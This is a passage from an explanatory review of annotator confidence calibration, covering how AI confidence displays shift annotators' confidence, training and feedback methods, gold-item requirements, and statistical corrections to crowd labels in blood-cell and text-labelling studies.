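Annotators may also need to see different confidence numbers once training is over. Hegeman's team cite a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made better decisions with an AI's help when the AI's stated confidence was higher. A manager who wants good labels now might therefore prefer to display higher confidence, even if displaying lower confidence would make annotators better calibrated when they work alone.

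The right display also depends on the learner. Cautious probabilities helped people whose estimates were too extreme, but they might worsen the calibration of underconfident annotators. Hegeman's team suggest adapting the display to each person, although a manager would first have to measure that person's calibration.

### Drifting towards an AI's confidence

Annotators can pick up an AI's level of confidence even without deliberate training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 American crowd workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. The workers made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and reported an average confidence of 80%. The workers' own predictions were right about 64% of the time and didn't improve.

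During the AI stage, workers' average confidence moved closer to the AI's, and part of this change remained after the AI was removed. The change took most workers further from their own accuracy, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident at that stage but less confident than the AI. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time becomes more overconfident if moving towards the AI raises their average confidence from 72% to 76%. Only 25 workers were both overconfident and more confident than the AI, so that moving towards it would reduce their overconfidence.

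Before the AI stage, more accurate workers tended to be slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. In the later stages, the correlation was close to zero.

Workers always gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's, so if the AI caused the drift, it must have done so through earlier items, and asking annotators to answer first won't prevent it. It also made no clear difference whether the AI advised the workers, shared the decision with them or decided alone while they watched.

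Half of the workers learned after each prediction whether they were right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's than the other workers' did, and by the last stage it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

However, every worker saw the AI, so practice could explain some of the change. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people became less underconfident during a task even without feedback. Li and colleagues argue against a general rise in confidence because some workers whose confidence started above the AI's became less confident. But that drop could be regression to the mean, since people who are unusually confident on one set of questions tend to be closer to average on the next.

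The blood-cell experiment is better evidence that an AI's confidence influences people, because it randomly assigned workers to different versions of the same predictions. The version with highly confident predictions didn't make the novices' reports more extreme, perhaps because almost half of them were already within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%.

### Contrary reasons, bets and feedback

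Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, used the same income task to compare three ways of improving workers' confidence reports. They randomly assigned 241 people on Prolific to four groups, each of which made 20 predictions without an AI:

- Before reporting their confidence, one group named features that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
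- Another group could bet up to ten coins, worth five cents, on each prediction.
- A third group first made 20 extra predictions with feedback. After each one they saw the right answer and whether their confidence had been too high or too low, and at the end they saw their calibration curve.
- The control group just made predictions and reported confidence.

Expected calibration error was lower with contrary reasons and with feedback than in the control group. Bets made no clear difference, perhaps because they weren't a proper scoring rule. Anyone who thought a prediction was more likely right than wrong could expect to earn the most by betting all ten coins, whether they were 55% or 95% sure.

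It is less clear whether the other two methods improved people's judgment of their own accuracy. All three treated groups got more predictions right than the control group, and an overconfident worker who gets more answers right becomes better calibrated even if their confidence stays the same. The feedback group had also seen 20 more correct answers, so they may simply have learned more about incomes. The researchers found no significant differences in how often workers were overconfident or underconfident.

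With only twenty predictions, chance also adds a lot to the measured calibration error. A perfectly calibrated worker's error averages about 0.16 if the reports are spread evenly over five bins, but about 0.08 if they all fall in one. A group could therefore appear better calibrated just because its members used fewer confidence levels.

The benefit of feedback appeared again in an experiment with 117 workers. The trained group had a lower calibration error and was more accurate both before and after seeing an AI's advice. But the untrained group again did not get the practice with right answers. When trained workers disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident, themselves or the AI. This reduced mistakes when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether its answer was right, and increased them when it wasn't.

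Workers found thinking of contrary reasons more mentally demanding than the other methods. Workers in the control group rated their confidence as more appropriate than workers in the contrary-reasons and feedback groups rated theirs, but the control group's was the least appropriate. Managers therefore can't rely on annotators to say whether they need training.

### Longer training and a failed replication

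More practice might teach workers to recognise which of their answers are right. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) gave Mechanical Turk workers 2,160 practice judgments over eight sessions. Each time, the workers chose the brighter of two images and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A program adjusted the difficulty to keep them right about 75% of the time.

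After every 27 judgments, one group earned points for the Brier score of their confidence ratings, while a control group earned points for the difficulty level they had reached. The first group's confidence ratings improved more, both on this task and on a memory test that neither group had practised.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the data and found that the improvement came suddenly, between the initial test and the first training session. Later sessions added no significant benefit over the control group. Rewards also began with the first training session, and the meaning of the confidence scale changed for the group trained on confidence. On the initial test, "1" meant very low confidence, which on a two-choice question should mean a 50% chance of being right. In training, the scoring formula treated 1 as 0%, 2 as 33%, 3 as 67% and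 4 as 100%.

Learning this code can improve a worker's score without making her better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If she rates a pure guess as 1, the formula treats it as a report of 0%, and her average loss is 0.5. Rating the same guess as 2 or 3 lowers her average loss to 0.28.

When Rouy's team repeated the training, they rewarded workers in every session and treated the scale as running from 50 to 100% throughout. They found moderate evidence that the training did not help workers tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The original improvement is therefore no longer good evidence that such training works. The new experiment doesn't prove that it is useless, though, because the team analyzed only 18 workers and compared them with the original control group instead of recruiting a new one.

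*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports a similar limit in two experiments with 518 adults. Feedback after each judgment reduced bias but didn't make people better at the task or at telling when they were right.

Keeping crowd workers in a long course is also hard. Of the 94 people Carpenter's team allowed to continue after the initial test, 25 left before the end, despite bonuses for completing half the sessions and for completing all of them.

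### How many gold items feedback needs

Personal feedback is only as reliable as the measurement it is based on. The formula for the typical error of a vote share also applies to an annotator's share of correct answers on gold items. The table uses it for two annotators who are both right 80% of the time. One always reports 80% confidence, so she is calibrated, and the other always reports 90%.

| Gold items | Typical error | Calibrated annotator looks at least 10 points off | Overconfident annotator doesn't look overconfident |
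|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 points | 40% of the time | 21% of the time |
| 50 | 6 points | 11% of the time | 5% of the time |
| 100 | 4 points | 2% of the time | 0.6% of the time |

A manager who gives annotators feedback based only on their raw results from 20 gold items would often tell calibrated annotators to change their confidence reports, and would tell about one in five overconfident annotators that they had nothing to correct.

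A calibration curve needs even more items, because each point on it uses only some of them. If 100 gold items are spread evenly over five bins and 80% of the answers are right, each point has a typical error of about nine percentage points. Ma and colleagues showed workers curves based on only 20 predictions. With four predictions per bin, the typical error would be 20 percentage points, so workers can't have learned much from the shape of the curve.

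Many annotators don't label enough items to get accurate feedback. The 480 people who labelled digits for Pavlovic and colleagues saw about 70 images each. If one image in ten had been a gold item, each person would have completed seven, and the typical error in their feedback would have been 15 points. At that rate, an annotator would have to label 1,000 images to complete 100 gold items.

Managers can instead put all the gold items at the start. The median worker in the blood-cell experiment made 380 judgments in 48 minutes, or about one every eight seconds, including time spent reading the instructions. At that speed, 100 gold items take around 13 minutes and cost about $2.50 at $12 an hour. This is a small expense if the worker will label thousands of images, but a worker who will label only 70 would spend more time training than labeling.

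For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), researchers hired people at $35 an hour to judge arguments between AI models. During training, the judges saw the right answers and a score that rewarded calibrated confidence. The researchers later removed the score, told the judges to aim for good calibration, and had all of them play a calibration game for one to two hours. The game cost $35 to $70 per judge in wages, but it is unclear whether it helped because there was no untrained group for comparison.

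Feedback during normal work is cheaper, but its form affects what workers learn. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes systems that train workers whenever they get a gold item wrong. This can teach them the task, but workers who see only their mistakes can't work out how often they are right. The choice of examples can also bias workers, as can the share of positive cases among the gold items, which *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) examines.

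When annotators stay only briefly, a manager could pool their results. Three hundred people answering seven gold items each give 2,100 answers, which is enough to estimate the group's average overconfidence to within about one percentage point if the items are varied. The manager could then show every newcomer how far off earlier annotators had been, as Friedman did with the officials. A cautious AI display doesn't depend on personal results either, although the novices needed 100 practice judgments to learn from it. Both methods would mislead a newcomer who is already underconfident, and seven gold items are too few to identify that person.

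## Correcting reports after they are collected

A manager can also correct annotators' confidence reports after collecting them, without training the annotators. Gold items show how often an annotator is right at each level of confidence, and a formula fitted to those items can adjust the rest of her reports. Unlike a general warning, this lowers the reports of overconfident annotators and raises those of underconfident ones.

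### Correcting each annotator

Epping and colleagues corrected blood-cell judgments with the linear-in-log-odds model. For each annotator, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the true type of each gold item from the log-odds of the annotator's report. They then used the fitted slope α and intercept β to correct the annotator's reports on all other cells.

Suppose an annotator's reports are too extreme and she tends to overestimate the probability that a cell is a blast, so the fit gives α = 0.5 and β = −1. Her reports of 80% become 42%, and her reports of 50% become 27%. A negative α reverses the order of the reports. That helps if she has confused the two kinds of cell, but a few unrepresentative gold items can also make α negative.

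In their first experiment, 360 workers from Mechanical Turk each judged 120 cells, of which 20 were gold items. Blasts made up 28% of the cells that workers gave a 0% chance of being blasts, and only 68% of the cells they gave a 100% chance. The corrected reports matched the observed frequencies much more closely, but the workers' average accuracy barely changed, from 65.3% to 65.4%, because most corrections move a report closer to 50% without crossing it.

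Correcting the reports did make the crowd more accurate. The researchers averaged the roughly 74 reports on each cell and called the cell a blast if the average exceeded 50%. They were right 81.6% of the time with the original reports and 85.1% with the corrected ones.

Correcting reports can change the crowd's label because overconfident annotators have too much influence on an average. Suppose one annotator gives a cell a 95% chance of being a blast and two others say 30% and 35%. The average is 53%, so the crowd's label is "blast". If the first annotator's answers on gold items give her a slope of 0.2 on the log-odds scale, her 95% becomes 64%. That still favors "blast", but the average falls to 43% and the label changes.

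The second experiment used the labelling app DiagnosUs, where many of the annotators were medical students. Correction raised the crowd's accuracy from 88.3% to 96.7%. Nine corrected reports per cell gave 89.0% accuracy, about the same as all fifty or so uncorrected ones. Epping's team had planned to study corrections to the crowd's average, but turned to correcting individual reports when they saw how well that worked. The second experiment makes it less likely that they had picked a lucky result, although it used the same cell images.

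The corrections needed surprisingly few gold items to work for the crowd. In the first experiment, the crowd was right 82.6% of the time when the researchers fitted each worker's correction on two gold items, 84.8% with six and 85.2% with ten. With two, the fit often turned all of a worker's reports into about 50%, which effectively removed that worker from the vote. Six answers are far too few to show whether a worker is overconfident, but errors in the individual corrections partly cancel when many reports are averaged. Relying on one annotator's corrected probabilities therefore requires many more gold items.

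Another way to cope with few gold items is to fit everyone's corrections together and pull each person's α and β towards the group's typical values. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner, Steyvers and colleagues, 2014) did this for forecasts of world events, where some people had made few predictions. The combined forecasts had a 28.2% better average Brier score than simple averages, and were better on 85% of the questions.

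### Why the average of calibrated reports is too cautious

Correcting every annotator perfectly doesn't make their average calibrated. Suppose half of all cells are blasts, and five calibrated annotators each give a cell a 70% chance of being one. Each has noticed something different, and their evidence is independent given the cell's true type. The odds from each annotator are 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and independent evidence multiplies:

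(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69, or a probability of 98.6%

The average of the five reports is still 70%. It treats five separate reasons to suspect a blast as if they were one.

If all five had noticed the same dark nucleus and nothing else, the combined estimate should be 70%, because the other four reports would add no information. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the evidence they share multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each annotator's private evidence multiplies them by a further 1.56, so each person's odds are again about 7/3. The shared evidence counts only once, so the joint odds are 1.5 × 1.56⁵ ≈ 14, or 93%.

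The problem is worse when blasts are rare. If 20% of cells are blasts, the odds before anyone looks are 0.25. An annotator who says 40% has odds of 0.67, so her evidence has multiplied the odds by 2.67. Five such annotators with independent evidence jointly support odds of 0.25 × 2.67⁵ ≈ 34, or 97%. Yet each of them thinks the cell is probably not a blast, and their average is 40%. Every report includes the starting probability of 20%, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) describes this as double counting that pulls the average too far towards 20%.

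Random errors also make reports more cautious, because near the ends of the scale they mostly push reports towards 50%. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites work by Baron and colleagues on this "end-of-scale" effect.

Forecasting researchers often "extremize" the average of several people's forecasts, moving it towards 0 or 100%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that how far to move it depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) criticises the usual methods as ad hoc, because they start with an average that doesn't fit how people form forecasts and then try to correct it.

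A manager with gold items can correct the crowd's reports without knowing how much the annotators' evidence overlaps. She can average their reports on each gold item and fit the linear-in-log-odds model to these averages, as if the crowd were one person. In the examples with equal numbers of blasts and non-blasts, the right slope is 5 for independent evidence, about 3 for partly shared evidence and 1 for identical evidence. When blasts are rare, the fit also needs a positive β to undo the double counting of the base rate.

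### Rare blasts on DiagnosUs

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, from the same team, tested both kinds of correction on a task where most cells are normal. People tend to miss a target more often and raise fewer false alarms when it is rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect.

The team first looked at older data from students who knew what share of the cells in each block were blasts. When 10% were blasts, the students missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed more. For example, if each voter has a 40% chance of recognising a blast, a majority of seven recognises it only 29% of the time.

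Some of these misses are reasonable. Suppose a cell has a feature that is twice as common in blasts as in other cells. If half of all cells are blasts, the cell has a 67% chance of being one. If 20% are, the chance is 33%, and an annotator who is paid for accuracy should answer "no". Even a perfect judge would therefore miss more blasts when they are rarer, though the researchers attribute the effect to cognitive biases. This matters for the manager because a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm, and accuracy counts them equally.

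In the field experiment, 290 annotators competed on the DiagnosUs app for prizes of $1 to $30, which went to the top twelve in each contest. A third of the cells were gold items, and annotators saw the right answer after each of these. The other two-thirds were unlabelled, and 20% of these were blasts. The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups. Blasts made up 20% of the gold items for two groups and 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

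When 50% of the gold items were blasts, annotators missed fewer blasts in the unlabelled work but raised more false alarms, so their errors were more evenly balanced. They had also seen more blasts, which made up half of the gold items and a fifth of the rest, or 30% overall. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how many cells it affects. Normal cells were four times as common as blasts in the unlabelled work, so a one-point rise in the false alarm rate affects four times as many cells as a one-point drop in the miss rate.

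The corrections had their largest effects in the groups where 20% of the gold items were blasts. The crowd figures in the table are averages over many random draws of nine annotators per cell.

| Source of the label | Share of blasts missed |
|---|---|
| One annotator, yes/no answer or uncorrected probability | 35–40% |
| One annotator, corrected probability | 58% |
| Nine annotators, majority of yes/no answers | 28% |
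| Nine annotators, average of corrected probabilities | about 55% |
| Nine annotators, average corrected again for the crowd | about 9% |

Averaging uncorrected probabilities also missed far fewer blasts than taking the majority of yes/no answers. An annotator who says 45% and one who says 5% would both answer "no", but the first raises the crowd's average much more.

#### Why individual correction made the misses worse

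The individual correction raised misses to almost 60% but cut false alarms from 10–15% to about 3%. Among 1,000 cells with 200 blasts, uncorrected annotators would make between 150 and 200 mistakes, while corrected ones would make 140 (116 missed blasts and 24 false alarms). When blasts are rare and annotators are often wrong, one annotator's report rarely justifies a probability above 50%. The correction lowered the reports accordingly, and blasts that fell below the 50% cutoff counted as misses. A manager who minds misses more than false alarms can keep the corrected probabilities and flag every cell above, say, 20%.

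Correcting only the individual reports produced the worst-calibrated crowd labels of all, worse than the uncorrected probabilities. Overconfidence in single reports had partly offset the caution that comes from averaging, so removing only the overconfidence left the average far too low. Adding annotators didn't help, and misses stayed at around 55%.

The calibration curve shows how large the error was. When the average of the corrected reports was between 29 and 43%, roughly 75% of the cells were blasts. If nine annotators had each reported 36% based on independent evidence, the earlier calculation would give more than 99%. So the annotators' evidence probably overlapped a great deal, though far from completely.

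The crowd-level correction raised these averages, which moved many of the missed blasts above 50%. Misses fell to about 9% while false alarms stayed near 3%, and the labels became the best calibrated of all. With the correction, larger crowds reduced misses further.

The experiment applied the crowd correction only to reports that had already been corrected individually, so we can't tell from it whether the individual corrections were necessary. According to Epping and colleagues, a companion paper found that crowd-level correction also improved the accuracy of labels made from yes/no answers and from uncorrected probabilities. A manager who has too few gold items to correct each person's reports could therefore start with the crowd-level correction.

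### What the trained networks inherited

The researchers then trained image classifiers on each kind of crowd label and tested them on cells not used in training. The classifiers mostly reproduced the pattern of errors in their labels. Those trained on majority answers missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% in the labels, and those trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest.

Calibration carried over less well from the labels to the networks. The networks trained on the best-calibrated labels were the best calibrated, but every group of networks had a higher expected calibration error than its training labels. Correcting annotators' reports therefore doesn't remove the need to check the network's calibration.

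In the earlier experiments by Epping and colleagues, where half of the cells were blasts, better labels also made networks more accurate. For DiagnosUs, a network trained on five corrected reports per cell was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for five uncorrected reports and 89.2% for all the uncorrected reports. For Mechanical Turk, correcting the reports raised accuracy only slightly when the researchers used all of them, from 86.0% to 86.9%. The uncorrected crowd labels were only 81.6% accurate, so the network trained on them had already averaged out some of their errors.

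These networks learned from labels the researchers had rounded to "blast" or "non-blast". Rounding discards the crowd's doubt, which soft labels keep, but soft labels can also pass on miscalibration. De Vries (2024) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how this affects a classifier. The companion paper, *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, trained networks on corrected soft labels. The resulting networks were more accurate and agreed better with expert judgments, but their calibration traded off against their similarity to human uncertainty.

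The overcautious AI that taught novices in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* was one of these networks. Fitting a slope to its outputs reduced Murphy's calibration error from 0.036 to 0.005 without changing any of its classifications, but its probabilities stopped resembling those of a person who finds some cells difficult.

### Using agreement instead of gold items

Some projects have no gold items. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead adjusts an annotator's confidence by how often other annotators agree with her.

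The first step combines the stated confidence c with the number of classes C, on the assumption that all classes are equally likely at the start:

adjusted confidence = c / (c + (1 − c)(C − 1))

With four classes, the formula turns a report of 90% into 75%. It treats the report as evidence to combine with the starting probability. If the annotator already meant that her label had a 90% chance of being right, the formula counts the starting probability twice, and the corrected report is too low.

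The second step compares how often she gives this label when colleagues do and when they don't. Suppose she calls 80% of tweets "anti-vaccine" when at least one colleague does, and 10% when none does. If her colleagues are a good guide to the truth, she is eight times as likely to give the label when it is right as when it is wrong. Her odds of being right then rise from 3:1 to 24:1, and her confidence from 75% to 96%. For an annotator with rates of 60% and 30%, the odds only double, and confidence rises to 86%.

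Wu and colleagues tested the method by training text classifiers on the resulting soft labels. One dataset had 3,221 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, sorted into four classes. The other had 1,480 fact-checks of COVID-19 disinformation, sorted into ten. The F1 score in the table measures how well the classifiers performed, with each class weighted equally, and higher is better.

| Soft labels | Tweets: F1 / calibration error | Fact-checks: F1 / calibration error |
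|---|---|---|
| Without stated confidence | 70.7 / 18.8% | 68.2 / 16.0% |
| With stated confidence | 74.5 / 10.6% | 71.1 / 9.6% |
| Stated confidence adjusted for agreement | 75.2 / 9.9% | 70.4 / 11.8% |

Using the annotators' confidence helped on both datasets. Adjusting it for agreement helped slightly on the tweets but made things worse on the fact-checks, where the annotators had fewer items in common and agreement was harder to estimate. The results varied a lot between test runs, so the small gain on the tweets is weak evidence. The test sets also included only items that annotators had agreed on or labelled with high confidence, which leaves out the cases where adjusting confidence matters most.

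Wu's team acknowledge a deeper weakness: the method treats poor annotators as reliable when they agree with each other. In the blood-cell task, it would assign higher confidence to "no" answers from annotators who all overlooked the same rare blasts.

### Probabilities from vote counts

Agreement between annotators can also be used to turn plain labels into probabilities, and many projects do this without checking whether the probabilities are calibrated. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared common methods on 39 datasets of human labels. Vote shares used as probabilities were underconfident, while more elaborate models were overconfident.

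Vote shares have the same fault as averaged probabilities. Suppose ten annotators each have a 70% chance of labelling a comment correctly, independently of each other, and abusive and harmless comments are equally common. If seven vote "abusive" and three vote "harmless", three votes on each side cancel out, leaving four for "abusive". The odds that the comment is abusive are then (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. That is a probability of 97%, whereas the vote share is 70%.

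More votes don't solve this. In a very large crowd of such annotators, about 70% will vote for the right label on every item, so the majority is always right but its vote share stays near 70%. Singer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, vote shares become calibrated as the crowd grows only if almost every vote is correct.

The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, then multiplies the evidence from the votes. Its probabilities would be calibrated if the model were right, but it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently given the true label. When several annotators are misled by the same comment, it counts one mistake as several pieces of evidence. GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, and CrowdFM is a neural network trained on artificial data to combine labels.

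Singer's team then applied temperature scaling, which fits a single number on items with known answers. With two classes, this is the linear-in-log-odds model with β fixed at 0. They also tried averaging the outputs of several methods before scaling, so that underconfident and overconfident methods would offset each other. The table shows the average expected calibration error.

| Method | As it comes | Temperature scaling | Mixed, then scaled |
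|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 12.0% | 10.6% | 8.5% |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| GLAD | 13.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| CrowdFM | 12.5% | 4.3% | 4.6% |

Scaling more than halved the error of the three elaborate models but did little to reduce it for vote shares. With only three or five votes per item, a vote share can take just a few values, and one number can't distinguish a share that came from reliable annotators from the same share that came from unreliable ones.

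Large datasets gave much better results. On the six with at least 1,000 items and an average of ten or more labels each, mixing and scaling reduced the error of vote shares from 12.3% to 1.9%. Dawid–Skene's error on these datasets was only 5.4% before correction, so its overconfidence on the other datasets may come largely from estimating error rates with too little data, and not just from shared mistakes.

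### When corrections fail

A correction is only as good as the match between the gold items and the real work. Suppose a manager fits it on gold items of which half are blasts and applies it to work of which 20% are. The correction learned that starting odds are even, so a corrected report of 70% should really be 37%. If she knows both shares, she can fix this by adding

logit(0.20) − logit(0.50) ≈ −1.39

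to β. This works if annotators treat gold items and other cells alike, which is likely when they can't tell them apart. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* recommends using two sets of gold items. One has the same share of positives as the real work and serves for measurement, while the other can have more positives and serves for feedback.

The gold items also have to match the ordinary work in difficulty. A correction fitted on unusually hard gold items will make reports on ordinary work too cautious, and adjusting β can't fix this because the slope is also wrong.

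Corrections also go out of date. Suppose a manager fits a slope of 0.5 for an overconfident annotator, who then takes a course and becomes calibrated. The old correction turns her accurate 90% into 75%. Annotators can also change without a course, as they learn the task or drift towards the confidence of an AI they work with. The DiagnosUs annotators saw the right answers throughout the contest, but each had a single correction for all her reports, which would be slightly wrong if her calibration changed during the contest. A manager can fix this by regularly adding new gold items and refitting the correction, although each refit on recent items uses fewer answers.

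Finally, no correction can supply knowledge that the reports lack. The crowd-level correction reduced misses to 9% by raising some averages above 50%, but the manager could have got the same labels by applying a lower cutoff to the uncorrected averages. To separate the blasts that are still missed from normal cells with equally low averages, she needs annotators who can tell the two apart.
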